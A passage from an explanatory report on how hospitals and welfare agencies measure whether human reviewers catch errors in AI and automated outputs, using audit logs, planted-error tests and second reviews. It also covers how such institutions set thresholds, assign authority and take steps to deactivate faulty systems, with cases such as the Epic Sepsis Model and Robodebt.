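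An AI warning can also correctly flag a patient with cancer but mark the wrong spot on the image. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes a retrospective test on 46 interval cancers found after screening with a three-dimensional type of mammogram. The AI marked the correct spot in 16 cases and the wrong spot in 11. A radiologist who finds healthy tissue at a wrong mark is right to reject the mark, but may still send home a woman with cancer. A reviewer who finds nothing at the marked spot should therefore look at the whole image again.

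In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, the AI acted as an extra reader, and radiologists did not see its results during their own reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that any examination with an AI score above a set threshold went to the consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. A single radiologist therefore could not dismiss the AI's warning, although automation bias could still affect the consensus meeting.

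### Errors in AI-drafted messages

Some hospitals use generative AI to draft doctors' replies to patients' messages. The doctor can edit the draft, send it unchanged or ignore it. The draft has no score or threshold to suggest how far to trust it.

In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. Some were factual mistakes, and others were omissions that could affect the patient's safety.

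*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. The detection rate was therefore about 25% to 35%. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload. With only 20 physicians from one hospital system, the true rate could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower. The physicians might also have been more careful with a patient they knew, or less careful at the end of a long clinic.

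Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each wrong draft without any edits. Since 13 to 15 did not fix the error, between four and eight must have edited the draft but left the error in. They may have only softened the tone or shortened a paragraph.

Records of how clinicians edit AI-drafted replies to patients in live use are hard to interpret. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few of the drafts and almost always needed to edit the ones they did use. The pilots commonly measured how much the text changed, but a large change may mean only that the drafts were too long, since they were generally longer than replies clinicians wrote themselves. Correcting a drug dose, however, may change only a single digit. The same problem would affect a count of edits to clinical notes that AI writes from a recorded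 consultation.

Low use of AI drafts does not show that clinicians review them carefully, because a clinician who ignores a draft may have spotted an error, preferred their own words or had no intention of answering. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. After the hospital improved its instructions to the AI, use rose from 12% to 20%. The AI also drafted answers to messages that needed none, and 80% of all messages received no reply.

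Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a larger study of draft quality, based on 146,000 real conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers built a tool that compares AI-generated replies with real ones, and used it to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and three smaller models. Such a tool could help a hospital estimate how many drafts are wrong, but the hospital would still have to check which errors remained in the messages that doctors sent.

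### Why the detection rate is rarely known

Hospital studies rarely measure what share of wrong AI outputs staff catch in routine care, because researchers usually don't know how many outputs were wrong. They often know how many outputs staff rejected, and sometimes whether patients did better.

| Evidence | How close to live care | What a reliable detection rate would still require |
|---|---|---|
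| Medication alerts | Logged behaviour | Expert review of accepted alerts as well as overridden ones |
| TREWS | Logged behaviour | Diagnoses that do not depend on the clinician's response, and a count of cases without an alert |
| MASAI | Randomised trial in routine screening | The AI's score for each cancer and each radiologist's response to it |
| German screening study | Routine use, not randomised | Later cancers among women with "normal" tags |
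| AI drafts in New York | Logged behaviour | A judgement of which drafts were wrong |
| Biro and colleagues | Simulation with practising doctors | The same test during ordinary work |

The missing information is often expensive or slow to obtain, because a hospital has to pay experts to review cases that staff consider closed, or wait years for a missed cancer to appear.

Hospitals already collect reports of incidents that harmed patients or nearly did. But the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that hospitals may miss AI errors unless they adapt their existing safety systems. It suggests adding AI categories to incident reports and giving frontline staff a way to flag worrying outputs.

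Such reports would help a hospital find recurring faults, but the hospital could not calculate a detection rate from them. Staff can report only the errors that someone has noticed, so a ward that misses every wrong output may file no reports.

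## Audit logs and tests of whether reviewers catch errors

An institution can use an audit log, a time-stamped record of each decision, to study what its reviewers did. To check whether they were right, it needs someone to find out the correct answer in at least some cases. Logs cost much less, and managers can easily mistake the figures from them for proof that reviewers catch errors.

### What a log has to contain

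A good log lets someone who was not there reconstruct a decision months later. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and ethical questions, recommends recording the system and its version, the relevant input and output, any important deviations and, where the output materially affects care, the clinician's interpretation. The aim is "reconstructability, not indiscriminate defensive documentation", so hospitals need not require doctors to write at length about every alert.

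Suppose an official at a benefits agency accepts a recommendation to suspend a claimant's payments. A bare log might contain only "Official 118, 30 March, 10:42, suspended". A full entry for the same decision could look like this.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Input data as they stood | Bank credit of £1,900 on 28 March; no payslip in the file |
| System and rule version | Earnings model 3.2; rules of 1 March |
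| Output | Suspend payments |
| What the screen displayed | Bank entries from 10:33:05; recommendation from 10:40:52 |
| Reviewer | Official 118, personal login, authorised to suspend |
| Actions and times | "Need more information" at 10:40:50; "suspend" at 10:42:10 |
| Reason | "Regular earnings above the limit" |
| Later outcome | 2 April: payslip shows that £1,150 was holiday pay. 9 April: agency restores payments |

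The bare entry proves only that someone using official 118's account suspended the payments. It doesn't show whether the official looked at the bank entries or saw the recommendation. The full entry shows that the official first wanted more information and changed to "suspend" 78 seconds after the recommendation appeared. One such change may be sensible, but if officials often change a correct first answer to match a wrong recommendation, the agency has evidence of automation bias.

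The log must preserve the data as they stood when the official made the decision. A link to the live file is not enough, because by the time the claimant appeals, the file includes the payslip and a reader could conclude that the official ignored it. The agency needs a copy that nobody can change, and it should add the later outcome as a new dated entry without editing the old one.

The model version matters because an update may change the output for the same case. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* advises hospitals to keep their own record of the deployed version and a log of changes, even when the vendor supplies the updates. Keeping these records will probably become harder. According to DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026), Jennifer McCaney of UCLA Health expects that nearly every product a hospital buys will soon contain an AI model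 updated on the vendor's schedule.

Even the full log entry shows only that the bank entries were on the screen. Neither it nor the written reason proves that the official read them, since people can sincerely cite evidence they never saw.

### What override counts can hide

The simplest measure from a log is the override rate, the share of all outputs that reviewers replace. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies, and only four gave override rates for alerts, which ranged from 12% to 38%. Most of the 50 tested software on old records, so they had no reviewers to observe.

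The override rate can change over time even when the reviewers have not. Reviewer A from the earlier examples catches 40% of wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 1% of correct ones. When 5% of outputs are wrong, A overrides 295 of 10,000. If an update halves the system's errors, A overrides about 198 while working exactly as before. If there is no update but A becomes careless and catches only 20% of wrong outputs, A overrides 195. The override rate falls by almost the same amount in both cases, but about 248 errors remain after the update and 495 remain when A becomes careless, counting both missed errors and wrong overrides.

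Recording the version helps to separate these explanations, because a fall that starts on the day of an update is probably related to the update. The cause could still be the new screen layout rather than better outputs.

Comparing reviewers' override rates does not show which reviewer is right. If one official overrides 2% of outputs and another 8%, the second may be more careful, more distrustful or responsible for harder cases. An agency can rule out the last explanation by assigning cases at random, as the bail court's shift system nearly did. It then knows that the two officials behave differently, but not whether the second is more careful or more distrustful.

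### How long a reviewer spent on a case

Time per case seems closer to what managers want to know, because checking a file takes time. Hospitals have a lot of data on this. American privacy rules require them to record activity in systems that hold patient information, mainly to detect improper access. The electronic health record therefore records when a clinician opens a chart, views a result or signs an order.

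To estimate working time, an analyst subtracts the time of each event from the time of the next. The clinician may have left the computer during a very long gap, so the analyst excludes gaps longer than a set cut-off. Suppose a doctor opens an AI-drafted note at 9:00:00, opens the laboratory results at 9:00:40 and signs the note at 9:07:40. The estimated review time is 7 minutes and 40 seconds with a ten-minute cut-off, but only 40 seconds with a five-minute cut-off, because the seven-minute gap before signing is excluded.

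Neither figure shows whether the doctor spent the seven-minute gap reading the results or talking on the phone. The log also doesn't record work away from the screen, such as examining the patient or asking a colleague. A hospital could watch a few clinicians at work and choose the cut-off that best matches what they did, but that cut-off may not suit another department.

Short review times are more informative than long ones. A doctor who signs a ten-page file after three seconds has not read it, but one who signs after ten minutes may not have read it either. What counts as short depends on the task. The German radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a "normal" mammogram, which might be reasonable for an experienced reader of images but not for an official checking a stack of payslips.

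### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known claim about review times comes from *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a March 2023 investigation by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Using internal records from the American health insurer Cigna, the reporters found that its doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A class action filed in California in July 2023 took the figure from the article, so it is not a second source.

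The doctors were using PxDx, a rule-based system, not machine learning, that checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on a list of accepted reasons for the procedure. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took about ten seconds to submit 50 refusals at once. The average of 1.2 seconds per claim is therefore the time for a batch divided by the number of claims in it, and does not mean that a doctor looked at each file for 1.2 seconds.

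Cigna disputed the article's account. It said PxDx was a simple way of matching codes, did not use AI and helped pay doctors faster for common, low-cost tests. It also said the check happened after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care, although a patient could still be left with the bill.

The doctors cannot have read the patients' files at that speed. If Cigna is right that the codes are enough to decide a case, the doctors may have had little to read, but then their approval added no real check. The figure doesn't measure how many refusals were wrong, so someone would have to read a random sample of the files to find out.

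### Planting errors in the queue

A planted-error test, like the ICO's "mystery shopping", directly measures how well reviewers catch errors, because the institution knows which outputs in the queue are wrong and can count how many of them reviewers reverse. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives two American precedents. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto the X-rays that airport screeners are checking.

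Airports call this technique threat image projection. Screeners see a message when they spot a projected weapon, or soon after they miss one. They would otherwise rarely get this feedback, because almost no passenger carries a bomb.

A benefits agency could copy the method by taking closed cases with well-established answers, attaching a wrong recommendation to some and mixing them into the ordinary queue. It should attach correct recommendations to others, because otherwise an official who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score, and the agency would not learn how often officials reject correct ones.

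The result of a test depends largely on which errors are planted. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library of items that represent what screeners are supposed to find, and accounting for the difficulty of each image, since an object's angle and the clutter in the bag affect whether anyone could see it. An agency that planted only payslips with impossible dates, which are easy to spot, would overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. It would do better to start from mistakes its own system has made.

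Reviewers may also recognise the test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger write in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected images look artificial, which could undermine their purpose. A planted case with an odd reference number would have the same fault. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests plausibly overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

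*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis, describes the reliability and validity of the airport measure as poorly researched. However, in data from several hundred screeners, scores on projected images predicted the results of covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This report has no comparable evidence for benefits officials or doctors, whose errors are more varied than failing to spot a prohibited item.

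Planting errors can also change the behaviour being measured, because people look harder for things they find more often. A reviewer with A's sensitivity who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should catch about 12% of wrong outputs when 1% of outputs are wrong. If planted errors raise that share to 2%, the same reviewer should catch about 20%. An institution that stopped after a brief test would report a catch rate of about 20%, even though its reviewers would go back to catching about 12%.

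Continuing to plant errors would lead the reviewer to catch about 20 of every 100 real errors instead of 12, but also to wrongly override about 18 of 9,900 correct outputs instead of six. This is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a wrong override.

### How many planted errors are enough

A small test gives a very imprecise answer. If reviewers catch a share p of n planted errors, a common formula for the 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is:

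[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

| Planted errors | Caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 39%–78% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 50%–69% |
| 370 | 222 | 60% | 55%–65% |

With 20 planted errors, an agency could not tell whether its reviewers catch well under half of errors or more than three-quarters. The formula also assumes that the results are independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if all 100 planted errors are variations on one mistake or if two reviewers handle most of them.

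Scores for individual reviewers take much longer to collect than scores for a team. In the airport data, a screener's score became reasonably reliable after about 100 projected images, provided the images were hard enough. If an official reviews 30 cases a day and one in 100 is a planted error, the official will need about 333 working days to see 100 planted errors. A team of ten will see 100 between them in about 33 days. The agency can therefore learn fairly quickly how the team is doing, but it should not rank its officials on a few weeks of results.

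An institution also has to decide when to test again. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes that a system update or a change of staff may make an old result out of date, and that designing these tests requires people trained in research methods. It suggests starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the checklist does not give a clear answer. That would save money, but a hospital with complete paperwork could then avoid the experiment, which is the most important test.

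### Objections from patients and staff

If a doctor accepts a planted false scan result attached to a real patient, the patient may get the wrong treatment. Airport tests avoid this kind of harm because the weapon does not exist and a message reveals the test before the bag moves on. A hospital can protect patients in a similar way by using invented patients or old scans, and by having the software block any order based on a planted result. It must also keep these cases out of medical records, statistics and any data used to train the system.

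These precautions work for scans, drafted messages and benefit files, but not for every task. A false sepsis alert could send a nurse to one bed while a real patient waits elsewhere, and an alert for an invented patient would send the nurse to an empty bed. For urgent work, a simulation outside the shift is safer, though it shows less about how staff perform when tired and busy.

Checking planted cases also leaves officials less time for real ones. At ten minutes each, 100 planted cases take nearly 17 hours. That is little time for a large agency but could be hard to justify on a short-staffed ward.

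Staff may object that the tests are meant to trick them and that their employer will use the results to discipline them. This concern is partly justified, because a reviewer with 90 cases a day may miss errors that anyone would miss at that pace. The employer can tell staff and their unions in advance that tests will take place, without saying when, and report results for teams rather than individuals. It can also show reviewers each planted error right after they decide the case, so that they learn from it.

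Telling staff about the testing programme probably makes them more alert, which is a reason to run it continuously. Secret testing would show more accurately how they ordinarily work, but it could damage trust and make them less willing to report real errors. For most institutions, those risks would outweigh the more accurate results.

### Second reviews of accepted cases

An institution can study real errors, without planting any, by asking an expert to judge a random sample of cases in which its reviewers accepted the AI's output. The expert should see the evidence but not the output or the first reviewer's decision. A third person then settles any disagreement.

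Suppose reviewer A has accepted 9,705 of 10,000 outputs, and experts check 500 of the accepted ones. They find 15 wrong, or 3%, which suggests that about 291 of the 9,705 were wrong. The experts also check all 295 of A's overrides and agree with 200. A therefore caught 200 of about 491 errors, a detection rate of 41%. Because the sample contained only 15 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 53%.

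The result depends on the experts being right. If they wrongly reject 1% of the correct decisions in the sample, they will report about five errors that do not exist, a third as many as the real ones. They can also miss the same errors as the first reviewer if the file lacks a crucial document. But second review avoids the risk from false cases, and the errors it covers are as difficult and varied as those reviewers meet in their work.

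### Why appeals are a poor sample

Appeals give institutions a second decision on some cases. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 requests, patients appeal 20 of the refusals, and the insurer reverses 18. The reversal rate is 90%, but nobody has re-examined the other 9,980 refusals, so the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 18 to 9,998.

People who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. They may have unusually strong cases, a doctor willing to write letters or enough money to wait. Other people accept a wrong refusal because they are too ill to fight it or do not know that they can. A reversal may also rest on a document that arrived later, so the first decision could have been reasonable at the time. Appeals do not reveal wrong approvals, because nobody contests them.

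A low reversal rate is no more reassuring, since the appeal body may be making the same mistake. The insurer could learn much more by giving 200 of the 9,980 remaining refusals a blind second review. If 30 of those 200 were wrong, it could estimate that about 1,070 to 2,060 of the 9,980 were wrong.

### The 90% claim about nH Predict

This problem affects a widely repeated figure about nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used it for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, their complaint, alleges that the tool has a 90% error rate, because more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders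 appeal.

Those proportions almost exactly match the example above. If they are right, fewer than two in every 1,000 refusals were reversed. The reversals show that some patients wrongly lost care, or at least that the first decision was overturned on review, but they do not show that nine in ten refusals were wrong. They also do not measure the tool's errors, because the tool only predicts length of stay and the insurer decides whether to refuse care.

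Appeals may be more common than the complaint suggests. KFF, an American health policy research group, found that patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of Medicare Advantage plans' refusals to approve care in advance in 2023. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals, or about 9.6% of all refusals. These figures cover all Medicare Advantage insurers and many kinds of care, so they cannot give an error rate for nH Predict either.

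UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide to the help a patient may need, and says it bases decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In November 2023 the news organisation STAT reported, based on internal documents, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted. If that is accurate, a low override rate would be weak evidence of the tool's quality, because staff had a target to meet.

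In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two contract-based ones to continue, without deciding whether the refusals were wrong.

### Oversight after a clinical system goes live

Hospitals can run these tests only if someone is still responsible for the system after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue overseeing the system once it was in use. The review proposes a six-point checklist for governing a system from design to maintenance.

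The finding does not support the conclusion of Yesil, a physician who writes about medical AI, that human oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live. In his short article, he does not name the review's authors or journal, so the result is hard to check. More importantly, researchers may not report a mechanism that the hospital has, especially if they set out to measure the model's accuracy and finished before routine use began. Twelve studies are also too few to represent hospitals in general.

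Other evidence supports a milder version of the claim. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) consulted health systems, developers and regulators in the United States for *AI Safety in Health Systems* and found no widely adopted practices for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI. They explain that staff may not know a tool is part of their work, so they can blame its errors on something else. Their remedies include a searchable inventory that names the person accountable for each tool, and a button for staff to flag strange outputs.

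About 50 people, including hospital executives and academics, discussed the same gap at a meeting in Los Angeles in July 2026. DHInsights reports that they considered the approval of new tools largely solved but had much less to say about who checks a tool 18 months later. One reason is the continuing cost of training and monitoring for each tool, which one executive said had not appeared in the business case for buying it.

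Researchers have not yet given hospitals a tested routine to adopt. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, calls for studies of how to measure over-reliance, alert fatigue and loss of skill alongside a system's accuracy. A hospital could start now by running a small planted-error test on one tool and repeating it after the tool's next update.

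## Emergency deactivation: triggers, authority and steps

A second review or a planted-error test may show that a system makes more errors than reviewers can catch. Overriding outputs one at a time is then too slow, and the institution has to decide whether to stop them for everyone. It usually has to make this decision before it knows what went wrong, because the system keeps producing outputs while staff investigate.

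### What nurses noticed in Michigan

The University of Michigan paused its Epic Sepsis Model alerts in April 2020 after complaints from ward nurses. Nurses reported alerts "at levels that felt untenable", Karandeep Singh, who led the hospital's committee on clinical AI, told Piatek in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The model raised an alert at a score of 6, which meant an estimated 6% chance of sepsis within six hours.

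Wong and colleagues later counted 43% more alerts for 35% fewer patients across 24 hospitals, which supports the nurses. The weekly figures show when a computer could have detected the increase in alerts.

| Week | Patients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,001–10,364 | 863–983 | 9%–10% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
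| One week later | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks later | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks later | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Four weeks later | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

If the hospitals had set an alarm for daily alerts 25% above their earlier average of about 920, it would have gone off in the third week after the first case, about when Michigan paused its alerts. An alarm set for alerts on 12% of patients would have gone off a week sooner. But that share also rises when hospitals cancel routine surgery and send healthier patients home, so the second alarm would be more likely to go off when the model is working normally. These figures combine four health systems, and Michigan's own numbers may have risen earlier or later.

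The nurses could tell that something had changed, but it was impossible to determine from their reports or the later count whether the cause was dataset shift or a ward full of sicker patients. Wong and colleagues point out that even correct alerts might have been less useful than before, since many hospitals designed their sepsis response around bacterial infections.

The study does not show whether the pause helped patients. To find out, researchers would have to compare how quickly patients with sepsis received treatment, and how many died, at Michigan and at similar hospitals that kept their alerts on. The pause presumably saved nurses some time, but nobody measured how much.

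### Setting a threshold in advance

An institution that waits for proof of a fault will stop too late. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, H the daily harm from leaving a faulty system on, and B the daily harm from switching off a sound one. Stopping is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, or when:

p > B / (B + H)

If leaving a fault in place would do nine times as much harm as an unnecessary shutdown, the institution should shut the system down once it thinks the chance of a real fault is above 10%. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. A hospital should therefore need stronger evidence to switch off a tool that speeds up treatment than one that only sorts paperwork, if their faults would be equally harmful.

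Operators rarely know p, so they need a threshold based on something they can count. Suppose experts at a benefits agency check 100 randomly chosen recommendations each week, and about 5% are normally wrong. If the agency stops the system whenever the experts find 12 or more errors, chance alone will cause a stop about once every four and a half years. If the true error rate jumps to 15%, the first weekly check has about an 84% chance of triggering a stop. The agency could also set a lower threshold of ten errors for a milder response, such as extra checks. Chance alone would trigger that response about once every eight months.

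Published guidance mostly leaves the threshold for deactivation to each institution. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), from a coalition that advises the US government on threats to healthcare, tells hospitals to define clear triggers for taking a system out of service. Its template lists a fall in accuracy, an unusual number of alerts and a sudden rise in overrides, but gives the size of the fall in accuracy only as "X%". Its example of a failure is a sepsis model whose sensitivity drops from 0.85 to 0.60, which means it would miss 40 of every 100 sepsis patients instead of 15.

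A weekly sample can miss a rare but dangerous fault, so reports from staff need a threshold too. The agency might investigate the same day if three officials independently report the same mistake. Jeff Gautney, chief information officer at the Chicago hospital group Rush, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI investment strategy for health systems* that frontline staff need to stay alert and report when an AI tool starts to go wrong, because such tools do not always give the same output for the same input. Joyce and colleagues recommend recording near misses as well as injuries, since near misses are often more common and can reveal a weakness before it harms anyone.

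### Who can order a stop

A threshold is useless if nobody on duty has the authority to act on it. If only a manager who works office hours can stop a system, a fault that staff discover at 6 p.m. on Friday will continue for 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday.

Joyce and colleagues propose naming an accountable person for each tool and giving oversight to a separate team from the one that introduces it, with different members if possible. A manager who argued for buying a system may be slow to accept that it is failing. At Duke Health, every AI tool has a clinical owner and a model owner. When staff flag a safety report as involving AI, a clinician from the AI governance team joins the review.

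The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests a security director as incident commander, supported by a clinical safety lead and others from privacy, law and communications. It also says the mechanism for disabling an AI system's access must require several people to authorise high-impact actions. This protects patients if an intruder or a mistaken employee tries to switch off a useful tool, but a nurse manager who sees a dangerous fault at 3 a.m. may have to wake a second person before acting.

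A hospital could reduce this conflict by letting one senior person on duty hide a tool's outputs for a few hours and requiring a second person to extend or widen the stop. Restarting should require more checks than stopping, because by then there is time to do them. Before a system returns to use, the council wants the hospital to find and fix the cause, retest the model on its original benchmarks and on data from the period of the fault, and review whether any patients need follow-up.

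### Stopping less than everything

Switching off the whole system is the surest way to stop its errors, but it also means losing the correct outputs. If the institution knows enough about the fault, it can use a milder measure and keep some of the benefit.

| Measure | What continues | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide outputs from staff | The system still calculates them | The cause is unknown and staff need to study it | Other software may still use the hidden outputs |
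| Exclude a group of cases | Outputs for everyone else | The fault affects a group that the software can identify | The fault may extend beyond that group |
| Return to an earlier version | All outputs, from the older model | The trouble began with an update | The older version has its own errors |
| Require manual approval | All outputs, as proposals | Reviewers can see the errors and have time to check | Reviewers may accept wrong outputs |
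| Switch off | Nothing | The possible harm is severe or the fault is widespread | Staff lose every correct output |

An earlier version of the model would probably not have solved Michigan's problem in 2020, because the patients had changed. Excluding patients with COVID-19 might have helped, but only if they were causing the extra alerts.

Manual approval is often the weakest measure, although it looks like a safe compromise. Michigan's unemployment agency found that 44% of the fraud findings that staff had helped make were wrong. When reviewers have already missed a system's errors, asking them to approve each output will help only if the agency also tells them what to look for or gives them more time.

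An institution that cannot tell which cases are affected should start with the broadest measure it can tolerate and narrow it later, because the first few reports may not show the full extent of the fault.

### From the first report to the last output

Suppose the benefits agency in the earlier example learns that its software mistakes holiday pay for regular wages. An official has just pressed the fault button because of a fourth such case in one week. The agency decided in advance to stop all the software's recommendations to suspend payments if it found five wrong ones with the same cause.

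| Time | Step | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 9:40 | Signal | The official reports the fourth case. |
| 10:30 | Threshold | The fault team checks 40 recent recommendations and finds seven with the same mistake. |
| 10:40 | Authority | The duty manager orders a stop without waiting for a committee. |
| 10:52 | Technical action | An engineer disables the recommendations, blocks their transfer to other systems and holds tonight's suspensions. |
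| 11:00 | Notice | Every official receives a message with the reason, the start time and instructions for open cases. |
| 11:20 | Proof | The engineer enters an invented claim that always used to trigger a recommendation, and none appears. |
| Next morning | Further proof | The payments team confirms that the overnight run suspended nobody because of the software. |

The agency should record both the time from the first report to the last output, which was 72 minutes, and the time from the manager's order to the last output, which was 12 minutes. A better switch could save at most those 12 minutes, because the agency spent the other hour confirming the fault and reaching someone with authority.

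An empty screen is poor evidence that the outputs have stopped, because there may have been no case to trigger one. The invented claim removes that doubt for only one route, so the audit log should also show no outputs after 10:52, and someone should ask the teams that receive the system's data whether anything is still arriving.

The engineer must preserve the model, its settings and its logs before repairing anything, as the Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to do. Otherwise the repair may erase the only record of what the faulty version did, and the agency will struggle to find the people it affected.

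### Outputs that survive the switch

Many hospitals and agencies cannot switch off their AI tools directly. The tool may run on the supplier's computers or form part of a larger product, such as a patient records system, that staff need all day. Joyce and colleagues say a hospital still needs its own technology owner for a tool it buys. Before launch, that person could arrange and test a local way to block the tool's outputs, such as hiding the field that displays them.

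A hospital that relies on its supplier to report a problem may learn of it late. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends contracts that give vendors at most 72 hours to report a compromised model where notice is required. A ward with three shifts a day could work nine shifts before hearing about it. Several products may also depend on the same model, so a hospital that stops one because of a fault in the model has to check the others.

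The supplier or a regulator may also stop a tool that the hospital would prefer to keep. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* describes bills in the US Congress that would require developers of the most advanced models to be able to shut them down. One security executive quoted in the article warns that embedded AI is hard to find, and another warns that workflows that depend on a model could fail overnight. Their companies sell security products and may benefit from such warnings, but both problems are familiar from ordinary software failures.

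Other programs can keep using copies of an AI system's output after the original is withdrawn. Suppose a hospital exports its sepsis scores every hour to a program that ranks patients for intensive-care beds. If an engineer hides the sepsis alerts from nurses at noon, the bed program may keep ranking patients by the noon scores, or by new scores if the export is still running. The hospital needs a list of every program that receives the scores, and someone has to mark the existing copies as invalid.

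Switching off the software may not stop decisions already in a queue. A welfare agency may approve a suspension in the afternoon, stop the payment overnight and send the letter two days later. If staff switch off the software that evening, the claimant can still lose the money. Staff therefore need a way to halt each later stage separately.

AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, are even harder to stop. A hospital might use one to open a patient's record, collect documents and send a request to an insurer. The agent has its own credentials for other systems, such as a service account or digital key, which may still work after an engineer closes the program. Another agent could also continue a task the first one started.

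The Health Sector Coordinating Council distinguishes taking an agent offline from interrupting it partway through a task. It asks hospitals to be able to interrupt a task, hold the remaining actions for a person to review and record where the agent stopped. It also asks them to list each agent's credentials, and to revoke or replace those credentials if they suspect a compromise. An agent should never work through an employee's account, because the hospital could not cut off the agent without also locking out the employee.

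Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause harm. If it has cancelled an old prescription but not yet ordered the new one, the patient is left without either. A person has to check the unfinished tasks as soon as the agent stops.

### Warnings that took years to act on

The Michigan hospital took weeks to stop its alerts. Official inquiries into welfare systems describe much longer delays. Two of the systems below applied fixed rules, and the one in Rotterdam used machine learning.

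| System | Early documented warning | Stop | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia (fixed rules) | Late 2014: government lawyers doubt that the method is lawful | November 2019: government stops raising debts from averaged income alone | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts |
| Targeted Compliance Framework, Australia (fixed rules) | About September 2023: the department learns of the fault | July 2024: cancellations pause | 964 people whose payments were cancelled |
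| Rotterdam's welfare-risk model, Netherlands (machine learning) | April 2021: the city's Court of Audit warns of biased results | Later in 2021: the city suspends the model | Roughly 30,000 recipients within its reach; wrongful investigations unknown |

Robodebt averaged people's income from annual tax records, which could make those with irregular work seem to have hidden earnings. Michigan's MiDAS fraud system could also do this by averaging income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, traced the legal doubts to advice given before the scheme began. The number of people in the table comes from the Federal Court, which approved a settlement with them in 2021.

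Several later warnings failed to stop the scheme because each had a limited effect. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, the rulings remained unpublished, and each one cancelled only the debt of the person who had complained. A 2017 report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised how the scheme treated people but did not settle whether the scheme was lawful. In 2018, an outside law firm concluded in draft advice that the method was unlawful, but the department left it as a draft.

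The government stopped about eight weeks after the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion in September 2019. By then officials had had reasons to doubt the method for almost five years. Nobody had defined how much doubt would be enough to pause it. The government was also counting on large savings from the scheme, so anyone who proposed stopping it had to explain a budget shortfall.

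The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises Australian jobseekers who do not meet requirements such as attending appointments. In April 2022, a change in the law let officials decide whether to cancel a person's payments, but the computer system kept processing cancellations as if they were compulsory. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2025 that the cancellations continued for about ten months after the department learned of the problem. If the cancellations occurred at an even rate, stopping them as soon as the department knew would have spared roughly 350 of the 964 people whose payments were cancelled.

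The department could have paused the cancellations while its lawyers studied the question. An unnecessary pause would have meant paying some people for a few extra months, whereas a wrong cancellation could leave a person with no income. When the department did act, it ended the most serious harm without shutting down the whole system. It paused the cancellations and kept the rest of the framework, including temporary suspensions.

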